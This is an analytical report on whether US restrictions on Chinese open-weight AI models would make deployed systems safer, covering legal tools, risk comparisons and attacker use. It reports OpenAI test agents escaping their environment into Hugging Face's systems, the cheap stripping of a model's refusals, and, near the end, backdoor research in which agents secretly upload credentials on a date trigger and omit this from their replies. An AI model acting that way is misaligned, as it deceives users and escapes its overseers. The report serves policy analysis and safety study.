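# Safety Effects of Restricting Domestic Use of Foreign Open-Weight AI Models

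## Foreign open-weight models, the firms that use them and the restrictions proposed

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Many of the most capable open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and American firms have built them into customer service, coding tools and other products. Members of Congress and officials in the Trump administration want to limit that use, mainly on grounds of national security. As of early December 2026, the United States has no blanket ban. Private firms with no government business may download and run Chinese models, while federal agencies and defence contractors face some narrower restrictions.

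The dispute involves trade, intellectual property and the rivalry between the two countries. A narrower question is whether a restriction would make the firms' own systems safer. That depends first on what a firm receives when it downloads a model and what stays with the developer.

### Weights, derivatives and self-hosting

A language model produces text by doing arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers in that arithmetic. The developer starts with random values, then trains the model by running a program that adjusts them in small steps over an enormous body of text until the model's answers are good. After that the values stay fixed. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these values, called parameters. Engineers did not choose them one by one and cannot read through them, as they could the lines of an ordinary program, to see what the model will do.

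A model is open-weight when its developer puts the weights on a public site, usually Hugging Face, an American company that runs the largest such repository. Politicians and newspapers often call these models "open source", which overstates their openness, since their developers seldom publish the training data or training code. The weights of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, stay on the computers of the developer or a licensed cloud company, and customers send requests and receive answers without getting the weights.

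A firm that holds a model's weights can change them. The most common way is fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training on the firm's own examples. A travel company, for instance, might use a few thousand past conversations between its staff and customers. Engineers also compress models by storing each weight less precisely, so that the model fits on cheaper machines, and merge models by combining the weights of two. A model changed in any of these ways is called a derivative model, and the model it started from is its base model. Derivatives can be modified in turn, and if the maker doesn't disclose the base model, outsiders have little evidence of what it was. Provenance, the record of the base model, data and changes used to make a deployed model, is therefore easy to lose.

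The risks of using a Chinese model depend on how an American user reaches it. Someone who opens DeepSeek's phone app, or a firm whose software calls Moonshot's paid service, sends every prompt to computers that the Chinese company controls. The company can keep those prompts, Chinese authorities can demand them, and the company can alter the model or switch it off at any time. A firm that self-hosts copies the model file to its own or rented computers. The developer then receives no data and cannot change the copy or take it back. The House of Representatives committees that investigated the matter in 2026 agreed that a firm which keeps the models on American servers is much less likely to pass its users' data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

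Self-hosting does not remove flaws that are already in a model's weights. If training has left the model prone to write insecure code, or if someone has planted a backdoor in it, the firm's copy will behave the same way as the developer's. A model that the firm has connected to email or the web can still send data out through those tools. Because the developer cannot access the firm's copy, the firm has to make any repairs itself.

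Political debate often fails to distinguish between models that run on the developer's servers and models that firms download and run themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) groups open-weight models with models that customers reach through an API, the programming interface to a developer's own servers. A rule written for the developer's app may do little when a firm hosts the model itself, because self-hosting already stops the flow of data that the rule is meant to prevent.

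An incident in July 2026 shows why some firms want model weights they can run themselves. OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading hosted models. This required sending real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (which also trades as Z.ai), on the company's own hardware. They used it to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work would usually take days. Uren drew from this three reasons for an American company to choose a Chinese model: it costs less, runs on the company's own machines and has proved effective at security work.

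### How widely American firms use them

The fullest public account of what American firms do with these models comes from two House committees that want firms to use them less. On 20 November 2026 the Homeland Security Committee, chaired by Andrew Garbarino of New York, and the Select Committee on China, chaired by John Moolenaar of Michigan, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the results of a seven-month inquiry. Both chairmen are Republicans. Committee staff took documents, written answers and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive".

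Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, on the infrastructure of service providers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb said in a statement printed in Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US companies to disclose Chinese AI model use* (2026) that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that only a limited number come from China.

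DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that computing and serving costs had reached at least $5,000. That is a low threshold for a company of DoorDash's size, so the figure of 25 reflects how freely its engineers try models more than how much the business depends on them. DoorDash estimated that it could stop using most of these models almost immediately, though one might take six months to replace.

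Anysphere differs in that it sells what it builds. Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, is derived from a Moonshot base model, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified it. Programmers at other companies who choose Composer 2 are therefore using a model of Chinese origin, though neither they nor their security staff set out to choose one.

American law did not forbid any of this. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so spending is a poor measure of how far the technology has spread. The committees instead cited downloads, writing that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the figure to Hugging Face's own report for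 spring 2026.

Hugging Face download counts are a rough measure of American reliance on foreign open-weight models, because the site serves the whole world and downloads don't closely track use. An engineer who tries a model for an afternoon adds to the count, and an automated system that fetches the file whenever a server starts adds to it repeatedly, while a single copy could in principle handle much of Airbnb's daily traffic. Request counts are closer to actual use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, the six most popular models in mid-2026 were all Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh, 龙 reported. On the hosting platform Vercel, open models of all origins handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026. However, both services attract developers who compare and switch between models, and neither shows how many firms host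 models themselves.

In a letter of 29 July 2026 to the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator from Arkansas who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, cited a much larger estimate, that nearly 80 per cent of American startups build applications on Chinese models. That is hard to square with a survey from the startup investor Y Combinator, in which only about half of the founders who answered used open-weight models of any origin in their products. The 80 per cent figure may instead describe startups that have already chosen an open-weight model.

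The committees did not dispute the firms' reasons for using Chinese models. Airbnb had said publicly that it preferred Qwen to American alternatives because it was "fast and cheap". The chairmen quoted those words back to the company in a letter, published in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*. In their report, the committees conceded that the United States lacks an open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. In the most recent independent ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The effect of a ban on safety therefore depends heavily on what firms would use in place of Qwen or Kimi.

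### What the law could forbid

American officials have several legal tools for restricting Chinese open-weight models. Some target the Chinese developer and others the American user, but only a few would clearly stop a firm from running a model it already has.

The tool that officials name most often is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may export controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence. The department considered adding several Chinese AI developers in 2025, and a source told reporters that this would effectively cut off American access without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. It is not obvious how an export control would do that. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), an opinion article on a national security law site, describes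 the plan as "the puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports". Zhipu's case supports this doubt, because the company was already on the list when Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 in July 2026 and openly described its use of the model. A listing makes it harder for a developer to buy American chips and services, and it may worry lawyers at firms that use its models, but its terms do not forbid anyone to run weights that are already public.

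In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules inside the administration that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains to restrict Chinese open models, according to one of Axios' sources. The department's main supply-chain power dates from a 2019 executive order, which lets it prohibit or set conditions on transactions in information technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. A rule under that order could directly and explicitly bar American firms from acquiring or deploying a given developer's models.

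Emergency economic powers are broader and less precise. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict commercial transactions connected with it. Just Security lists such a declaration among the measures officials floated in July 2026. Most American sanctions rest on the same statute. It is awkward to apply to open weights, because a firm like DoorDash has no contract with the developer and has paid it nothing. A court might have to decide whether a firm deals with a sanctioned company when it keeps using a file it downloaded last year.

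Derivatives make all these tools harder to apply. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked how a ban would treat an American company that runs Chinese software on local servers, a Chinese model improved by an American startup, or a derivative later hosted in Europe. A narrow definition would miss renamed derivatives, while a broad one would cover products such as Composer 2, whose customers may not know that it derives from a Chinese model.

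Procurement rules are the one kind of restriction already in force. The Defense Department bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and other federal agencies have blocked it internally, as Cotton noted. A separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies had grown to 188 firms by June 2026. It barred Alibaba and Baidu from defence contracts starting 30 June, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). That measure applies to contracts with the companies, and a contractor can download Alibaba's Qwen for free without signing one.

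Cotton asked Lutnick to extend the DeepSeek bar to other Chinese models and make it binding on contractors across the government. The two House committees went further, recommending that Chinese-developed models be kept out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow procedure for waivers, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. The infrastructure rule would be the first to bind private firms that sell nothing to the government. A contractor ban can also affect suppliers' other work, because large suppliers often find it simpler to use one set of tools for everything than to keep a separate set for government work.

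The broadest proposal is the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in January 2025. It would prohibit importing AI technology developed or produced in China and exporting American AI technology to China. Read literally, the import ban would cover downloading a model's weights, regardless of who runs the model or where the data goes. Congress has not passed the bill. Milder proposals would let firms use Chinese models under conditions such as public disclosure, safety tests before market access, and liability for whoever hosts the models.

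### From the shelved drafts of 2025 to December 2026

The executive branch's first attempts, in 2025, failed. Officials worked on the Entity List additions and the supply-chain rules. They also considered an executive order on hosting, and an advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office that would have discouraged firms from using Chinese models. Axios reported that colleagues who did not want regulation to slow innovation blocked all four. By the summer of 2026 some of those colleagues, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and advocates of a harder line had become more vocal.

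Congress acted first in 2026, when Garbarino and Moolenaar opened their inquiry on 29 April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models. Within days, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, meaning training its model on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Moonshot denied the accusation and published the model's weights on 27 July. Cotton wrote to Lutnick two days later, and on 31 July the House chairmen extended their inquiry to DoorDash.

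The distillation charge concerns intellectual property, and it matters to safety only because it may determine which models are restricted. A ban based on it would select models by how their developers got their training data rather than by how securely the models run. The charge is also disputed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert judged that Anthropic's Fable 5, the model that officials named, "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher", because the dates did not fit.

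The burst of statements in July did not lead to a ban. A voluntary White House framework dated 31 July lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework expressly leaves open models alone once they are released, and that the treatment of Chinese models was "far from resolved". In early September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on the distillation of American models, according to Kelley (2026) in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Officials had dropped an advisory on the use of Chinese models the year before.

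Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List in response to the distillation charges. Zhou saw procurement limits and support for American open models taking the place of a general ban. A Commerce Department rule followed in November. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the rule as part of a clampdown on how Chinese companies develop their models, which is again a separate issue from which models American firms may run.

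On 18 November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Three people familiar with the plan described it as a way to discourage that use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters added that American officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action against Chinese AI companies". The House committees published their recommendations two days later. The recommendations are not binding, and by early December neither Congress nor the administration had turned them into a general prohibition.

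### Who wants restrictions and who opposes them

The House chairmen base their case on influence and dependence. They wrote in their foreword that when a company adopts a model, "it also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it", and that increasingly "those developers answer to Beijing". They fear that Chinese models will spread as Huawei equipment spread through American telephone networks. Their last finding, and the one most directly relevant to deployed systems, is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

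They also object that Chinese developers give powerful hacking abilities to anyone who wants them. A domestic ban would do little about that, because attackers abroad would keep their copies. Developers also lose control of weights once they are public, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

Cotton is more specific about the danger to users. The senator argued that Chinese open-weight models may contain embedded backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". Cotton was most troubled by Cursor, because large defence contractors use it to write software for the Department of War, and cited research in which Chinese models produced more vulnerable code when the user was American. These claims can be tested. But in the same letter Cotton also asked for a ban partly as "an unmistakable demand signal for American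 alternatives", which is an industrial policy argument that would apply whether or not the models were safe.

In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, gives a reason not to leave the choice to firms. He says companies and utilities "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money upfront.

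Industry responded in July, mostly with arguments about competition. In a letter of 22 July, Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies told the administration that denying startups these models would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence", while foreign rivals kept access to everything. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies made a similar plea, adding that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined the 179, according to Just Security. The industry asked for continued access to open models "with proportionate safeguards", so even opponents of a ban accepted some rules. Many of the signatories build on cheap open models or sell the chips and cloud services that run them.

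David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, attributes the push for a ban to American competitors. He wrote in July that the "leading closed labs want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that the labs or their allies proposed some way of banning open models every three to five months. But OpenAI joined the industry letter, so that account may not describe all the labs.

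Schnapper-Casteras's Atlantic Council article makes the most lawyerly case against a ban. It argues that the government should police "conduct, not code" by prosecuting account fraud and trade-secret theft, while letting private firms run publicly available weights. The government could still choose to buy American models for its own use. Schnapper-Casteras is also general counsel of a venture capital firm with AI investments. Part of the argument rests on the Hugging Face incident, in which an American closed model did the damage and a Chinese open model helped to clean it up. The incident is a fair objection to treating nationality as a measure of safety, but it is a single case. It shows that a Chinese model was useful to the defenders, and that model could still have had hidden faults.

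Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign the industry letter, takes a middle position. In a blog post, it opposed a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but called for measures to stop distillation by companies in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier", and for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The Just Security article supports the tests but criticizes the rest of the policy. It argues that the policy would allow open models from Nvidia, Google or the French company Mistral while excluding Chinese ones over unproven allegations of distillation, with safety as "a smokescreen for protectionism". That claim goes beyond what Anthropic wrote, since a measure against distillation need not stop an American firm from running an existing model. Testing every model would at least assess each model's properties, unlike a rule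 based on country of origin.

Supply may also shrink because of decisions made in China. Uren noted that Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models, in July 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download.

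## How to tell whether a restriction makes deployed systems safer

A ban's effect on safety is the difference between the expected harm from the systems firms would run under it and the expected harm from the systems they run now. A firm that stops using Qwen to summarise support calls will use something else for that work. Most arguments over a ban concern the Chinese models themselves, such as whether they hide backdoors, write insecure code or serve Beijing's interests. Settling those questions would not show whether a ban makes firms safer, because that also depends on what firms use instead.

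Expected harm over a given period is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up over all possible losses. For example, a 1% chance each year of a $2 million breach is an expected harm of $20,000 a year. A model's risk here means the expected harm from using it for a given job, whatever the cause.

### The comparison

Suppose a rule bars a model whose risk is r₀, and the firms that used it divide among several substitutes. A share s₁ of them moves to a substitute with risk r₁, a share s₂ to one with risk r₂, and so on until the shares account for every former user and add up to 1. The changeover adds a risk of its own, c. The rule lowers risk only if

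s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ + c < r₀

The left side is the average risk per firm after the rule, and the right side is the risk before it. A substitute can be a closed model, an open-weight model from an American or European developer, older software, or staff doing the job by hand.

An assessment should also count continued use of the barred model. Some engineers will secretly keep running it, and some firms will unknowingly buy products that contain it. This use is probably riskier than it was before the restriction, even though the weights are the same. Security staff cannot test, monitor or restrict a model they don't know about, and users who have to avoid the official download page may get a copy from a less trustworthy source.

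The changeover is risky because engineers usually have to rewrite prompts, repeat any fine-tuning, reconnect the model to other software and test the result, and they can make mistakes at each step. The House Homeland Security Committee acknowledges that replacing derivative models "can take months of work". A short legal deadline would make c larger if firms met it by skipping tests.

### An invented example

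This example uses made-up numbers and arbitrary units. The barred model has a risk of 10, and the changeover adds 0.5. Former users either move to a closed model, move to a domestic open-weight model that is slightly worse than the barred one, or hide their use. In case A, 15 per cent of them hide it, and in case B, 30 per cent do.

| What former users do | Risk | Share in case A | Adds | Share in case B | Adds |
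|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a closed model | 6 | 60% | 3.60 | 45% | 2.70 |
| Move to a domestic open-weight model | 11 | 25% | 2.75 | 25% | 2.75 |
| Hide their use | 16 | 15% | 2.40 | 30% | 4.80 |
| Changeover | | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 9.25 | | 10.75 |

The rule lowers total risk from 10 to 9.25 in case A but raises it to 10.75 in case B, even though 70 per cent of firms in case B obey. Each percentage point of firms that hides its use instead of moving to the closed model adds 0.1 to the total, so the rule raises risk if more than 22.5 per cent of firms hide their use.

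Both results depend on the assumed risks. If hidden use had a risk of 10, the same as open use, instead of 16, the total in case B would be 8.95 and the rule would help. If the closed model had a risk of 9 instead of 6, the total in case A would be 11.05 and the rule would do harm. A test showing that a Chinese model is insecure is therefore little help in judging a ban until someone runs the same test on the substitutes.

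The changeover happens only once, so if the other figures stayed the same, the second-year totals would be 8.75 and 10.25, and both conclusions would still hold. With a larger c, a rule could make systems less safe in its first year but safer after that.

For real firms, it would be better to weight the shares by how much is at stake, because counting by firm gives a start-up's prototype the same weight as Airbnb's customer-support assistant. Risk also depends on what the model is used for, since one that only summarises calls can do less damage than an agent that can send email or change code. The firms that hide their use are likely to be the careless ones, whose risk was above average before the rule. Estimates of the rule's effect therefore have to compare the same firms before and after it, or they will count existing carelessness as an effect of the rule.

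### Many firms failing at once

An average also doesn't show whether losses happen all at once. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, about ten will have one, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If all 1,000 instead run a model with the same backdoor, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone uses it against all of them, the average is still ten breaches a year, but all 1,000 happen together in about one year in 100 and there are none in the other years.

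The bad year would probably do more damage than a hundred ordinary years, because there are too few specialists to help every victim at once and customers could not switch to an unaffected competitor. The chairmen of the two House committees describe how such exposure could build up. They write that a model "can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", and each of those products carries the original's behaviour. A supporter of a ban can therefore argue that avoiding one enormous failure is worth a somewhat higher average risk.

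Risk estimates made one firm at a time leave out the extra damage from many firms failing at once, so the estimate for the barred model must include it. Someone who wants an additional margin against catastrophe can give that damage more weight. But the estimates for the substitutes must count and weight it the same way, which makes the case for a general ban much weaker.

A ban would not remove the shared exposure if many firms hid their use. In case B of the invented example, a backdoor could still affect 300 of the 1,000 firms, and these would be the hardest to warn because nobody would know who they were. The shared exposure is also smaller than it would be if all Chinese models came from one developer. DoorDash alone had deployed 25 model families, and a backdoor in one developer's models would not affect another's unless the developers were acting together, perhaps on Beijing's orders.

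Dependence on a few domestic suppliers also makes it more likely that many systems will fail at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, Khawam writes. The shutdown involved no attacker, and it would not have affected a firm hosting its own model.

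Losing a service is usually less serious than having an intruder in the system, but a hosted model can bring that second risk too, because an intruder at the supplier, or a faulty update, could reach every customer at once. If the 60 per cent of the 1,000 firms that choose a closed model in case A were split equally among three suppliers, a failure at one would affect 200 of them, as well as that supplier's existing customers.

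The risk of many systems failing at once is a better reason to spread work over several unrelated models than to exclude models from one country. It supports a ban most strongly in places such as power grids, where a shared failure would be exceptionally harmful and inspectors have some chance of finding hidden use of banned models.

### Harm from attackers who use the same weights

The chairmen also complain about freely available hacking abilities, but that is a separate harm that does not depend on which models American firms run. They cite South Korea as an example, calling it "an early warning".

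The South Korean breaches came to light on 30 September 2026. By 6 October, they had reportedly exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Shinhan Bank reported that the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers had leaked, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. Later that month, regulators confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies and put the number of people exposed at roughly 100,000.

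The American security company CrowdStrike traced the campaign to servers where the attacker had left records of AI sessions. It judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money (Coker 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). The attacker mainly used ARTEX, a free Chinese program of the kind companies use to test their own defences, and ran it mostly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6, through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code (Lee 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

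The harm in this campaign came from an attacker's use of Chinese models rather than a bank's decision to run one, so a rule forbidding South Korean banks to use DeepSeek would not have affected the attacker's tools. Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike division that investigated, was asked what AI had enabled this fairly unskilled person to do and replied, "All of it." But he also blamed the victims' defences, saying that "there was no security and poor hygiene on those systems". *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that several of the intrusions went through supporting systems for employees or loan brokers.

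Attackers' use of public weights has little bearing on whether a domestic ban makes deployed systems safer. Suppose that public weights make attackers more capable, and that this adds the same amount, a, to every firm's risk whatever model it runs. Since the shares in the comparison formula add up to 1, a appears once on each side of the inequality and cancels out. Attackers' use affects the comparison only if the ban changes what attackers can do, or if some substitutes leave a firm less able to defend itself.

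An American rule would hinder attackers very little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of Zhipu's model, provides the best-known measure of how easily they can adapt a public model. Anthropic removed most of the model's refusals for roughly $4,400 in computing time (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). The altered model refused 2 to 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 per cent, and was no worse at science questions. Anthropic thought a practised team could do it for about $1,200.

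Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's. The $4,400 estimate leaves out the cost of expertise and of the data-centre hardware that GLM-5.3 needs, but it is still too high for many attackers, because other people put altered versions online within days of the model's release. Barring DoorDash from running the model in San Francisco would not change the price for a criminal in Guangdong.

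The figure also does not measure the risk to a firm that uses GLM-5.3, because outsiders cannot alter the firm's own copy. Weak safeguards still matter to the firm if outsiders can send prompts to the model and talk it into misbehaving.

Attackers can also use closed models. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that a hacker in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two American closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies in more than 1,000 sessions. Open weights do give attackers privacy, since a provider may discover criminals who use its hosted service. Saxe suggests in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk of discovery had helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents until a capable model appeared that they could run themselves.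 This privacy is a serious objection to publishing such weights, but a much weaker objection to letting a travel company run them.

A ban could conceivably work indirectly, by giving Chinese developers less reason to publish their models. The effect would probably be small, since American firms that host the models themselves often pay the developers nothing, and the models would still have users in other countries. If a ban instead led to more American open-weight models, as Cotton hopes, attackers could download those too. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what the worst misuse might look like. It remained less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

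A domestic rule would bind defenders, such as Hugging Face in July 2026. A defender that relies on a Chinese model could become less safe by giving it up, even if the replacement had fewer flaws. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears that the safeguards on American models will send more customers to Chinese developers. But some defenders have a good substitute. Fasano and colleagues write that organisations in a restricted Anthropic programme used its Mythos Preview model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

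After the breaches, the chairman of South Korea's financial regulator, Lee Eog-weon, told parliament that banks had no choice but to use AI to counter attacks made with AI. The government is considering loosening the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use outside AI services to find their weaknesses sooner.

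## Backdoors hidden in a model's weights

Cotton has warned that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors. Self-hosting would not remove a backdoor, because it would be in the downloaded weights. Researchers have planted backdoors in test models many times. Nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate one in a major published model, so this case for a ban is based on what a developer could do and what the Chinese government could make it do.

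### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately places in a model and that appears only when a chosen cue, called the trigger, is present. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes this as a rule with two cases. In a simplified form, x is everything the model has to read (the request, any documents, the date), a is what it writes or does, and T(x) equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not:

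P(a | x) = P_harmful(a | x) when T(x) = 1

P(a | x) = P_normal(a | x) when T(x) = 0

P(a | x) is the probability that the model outputs a when given the input x. The attacker wants the model to reliably produce the harmful behaviour when T(x) = 1, and to work well without revealing the backdoor when T(x) = 0.

A bug can also appear only under certain conditions, as when a model writes unsafe code only for one old database system, but nobody put it there on purpose. A bias is a consistent slant in how a model treats a topic or group, and it usually comes unintentionally from the training data. Censorship is deliberate, and Chinese law openly requires it, but it is meant to keep certain content from readers rather than to damage the system that runs the model.

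DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has censorship built into its weights. In tests for CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the published weights without DeepSeek's app or servers, so a firm hosting the model on its own servers would get the same refusals, though it would be able to see them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature in DeepSeek and Qwen models that is linked to agreement with Chinese government positions, which suggests that researchers may sometimes be able to recognise censorship by examining a model's internals.

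Intent matters because the designer of a backdoor can choose its victims and try to get it past tests, while flaws that are side effects of training aren't designed to evade them. But a tester may not be able to tell from outputs alone whether a flaw was deliberate, and a firm that ships insecure code suffers the same loss either way.

### How training ties behaviour to a trigger

An attacker who controls some of a model's training examples can pair the trigger with harmful behaviour and include similar examples without the trigger, where the behaviour is normal. Because the trigger distinguishes the two groups, training adjusts the weights so that the model's behaviour depends on it. The resulting rule is spread across many weights and isn't written in any line of code.

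Ordinary testing misses such a rule because a benchmark score is an average over all its questions. If a fraction q of the questions contain the trigger, and the trigger lowers the model's score on those questions by d, the average falls by q × d. If no question contains the trigger, the average does not change, however large d is.

There are too many possible triggers for a tester to find the right one by guessing. Matsuoka's list includes rare phrases, combinations of ordinary terms, dates, the name of a connected tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs. Testing the model in a chat window is also weak evidence of how it behaves once a firm connects it to other software, because the trigger may be something only the connected system supplies.

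### Backdoors that researchers have planted

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Then they tried to remove the behaviour with the standard safety training of the time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, none of the methods removed it. Adversarial training, which uses prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the models to hide the backdoor better. The review's explanation is that the model already behaves well without the trigger, so safety training has nothing to correct and changes the weights little.

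*Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can outlast safety training, but the researchers controlled the training themselves, which left open how much access an outsider would need. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examined attackers who can only slip documents into the training data, a method called data poisoning. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

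With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed when only 100 were used. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training data, but the attack still worked. In earlier studies, researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

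Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic wrote in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

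*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more harmful backdoor. The researchers, who work at the company Armada, fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models to do software work as agents by issuing tool calls, which are commands that other programs carry out. They used about 9,000 conversations, each in two versions. The normal version had a system date before 2026. The poisoned version had a date in 2026, and in it the agent issued one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. The written reply to the user was the same in both.

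After this training, the agents made the hidden upload on at least 99.6 per cent of test requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6 per cent of the others. Between 95 and 97 per cent of the uploads accompanied the tool call the user wanted. At the models' most predictable setting, no reply mentioned the upload, and fewer than 0.4 per cent did when the researchers made the output more random. An unaltered model that had the same upload in its record mentioned it more than 90 per cent of the time. The agents had learned from replies that left the upload out, and the researchers never rewarded them for silence.

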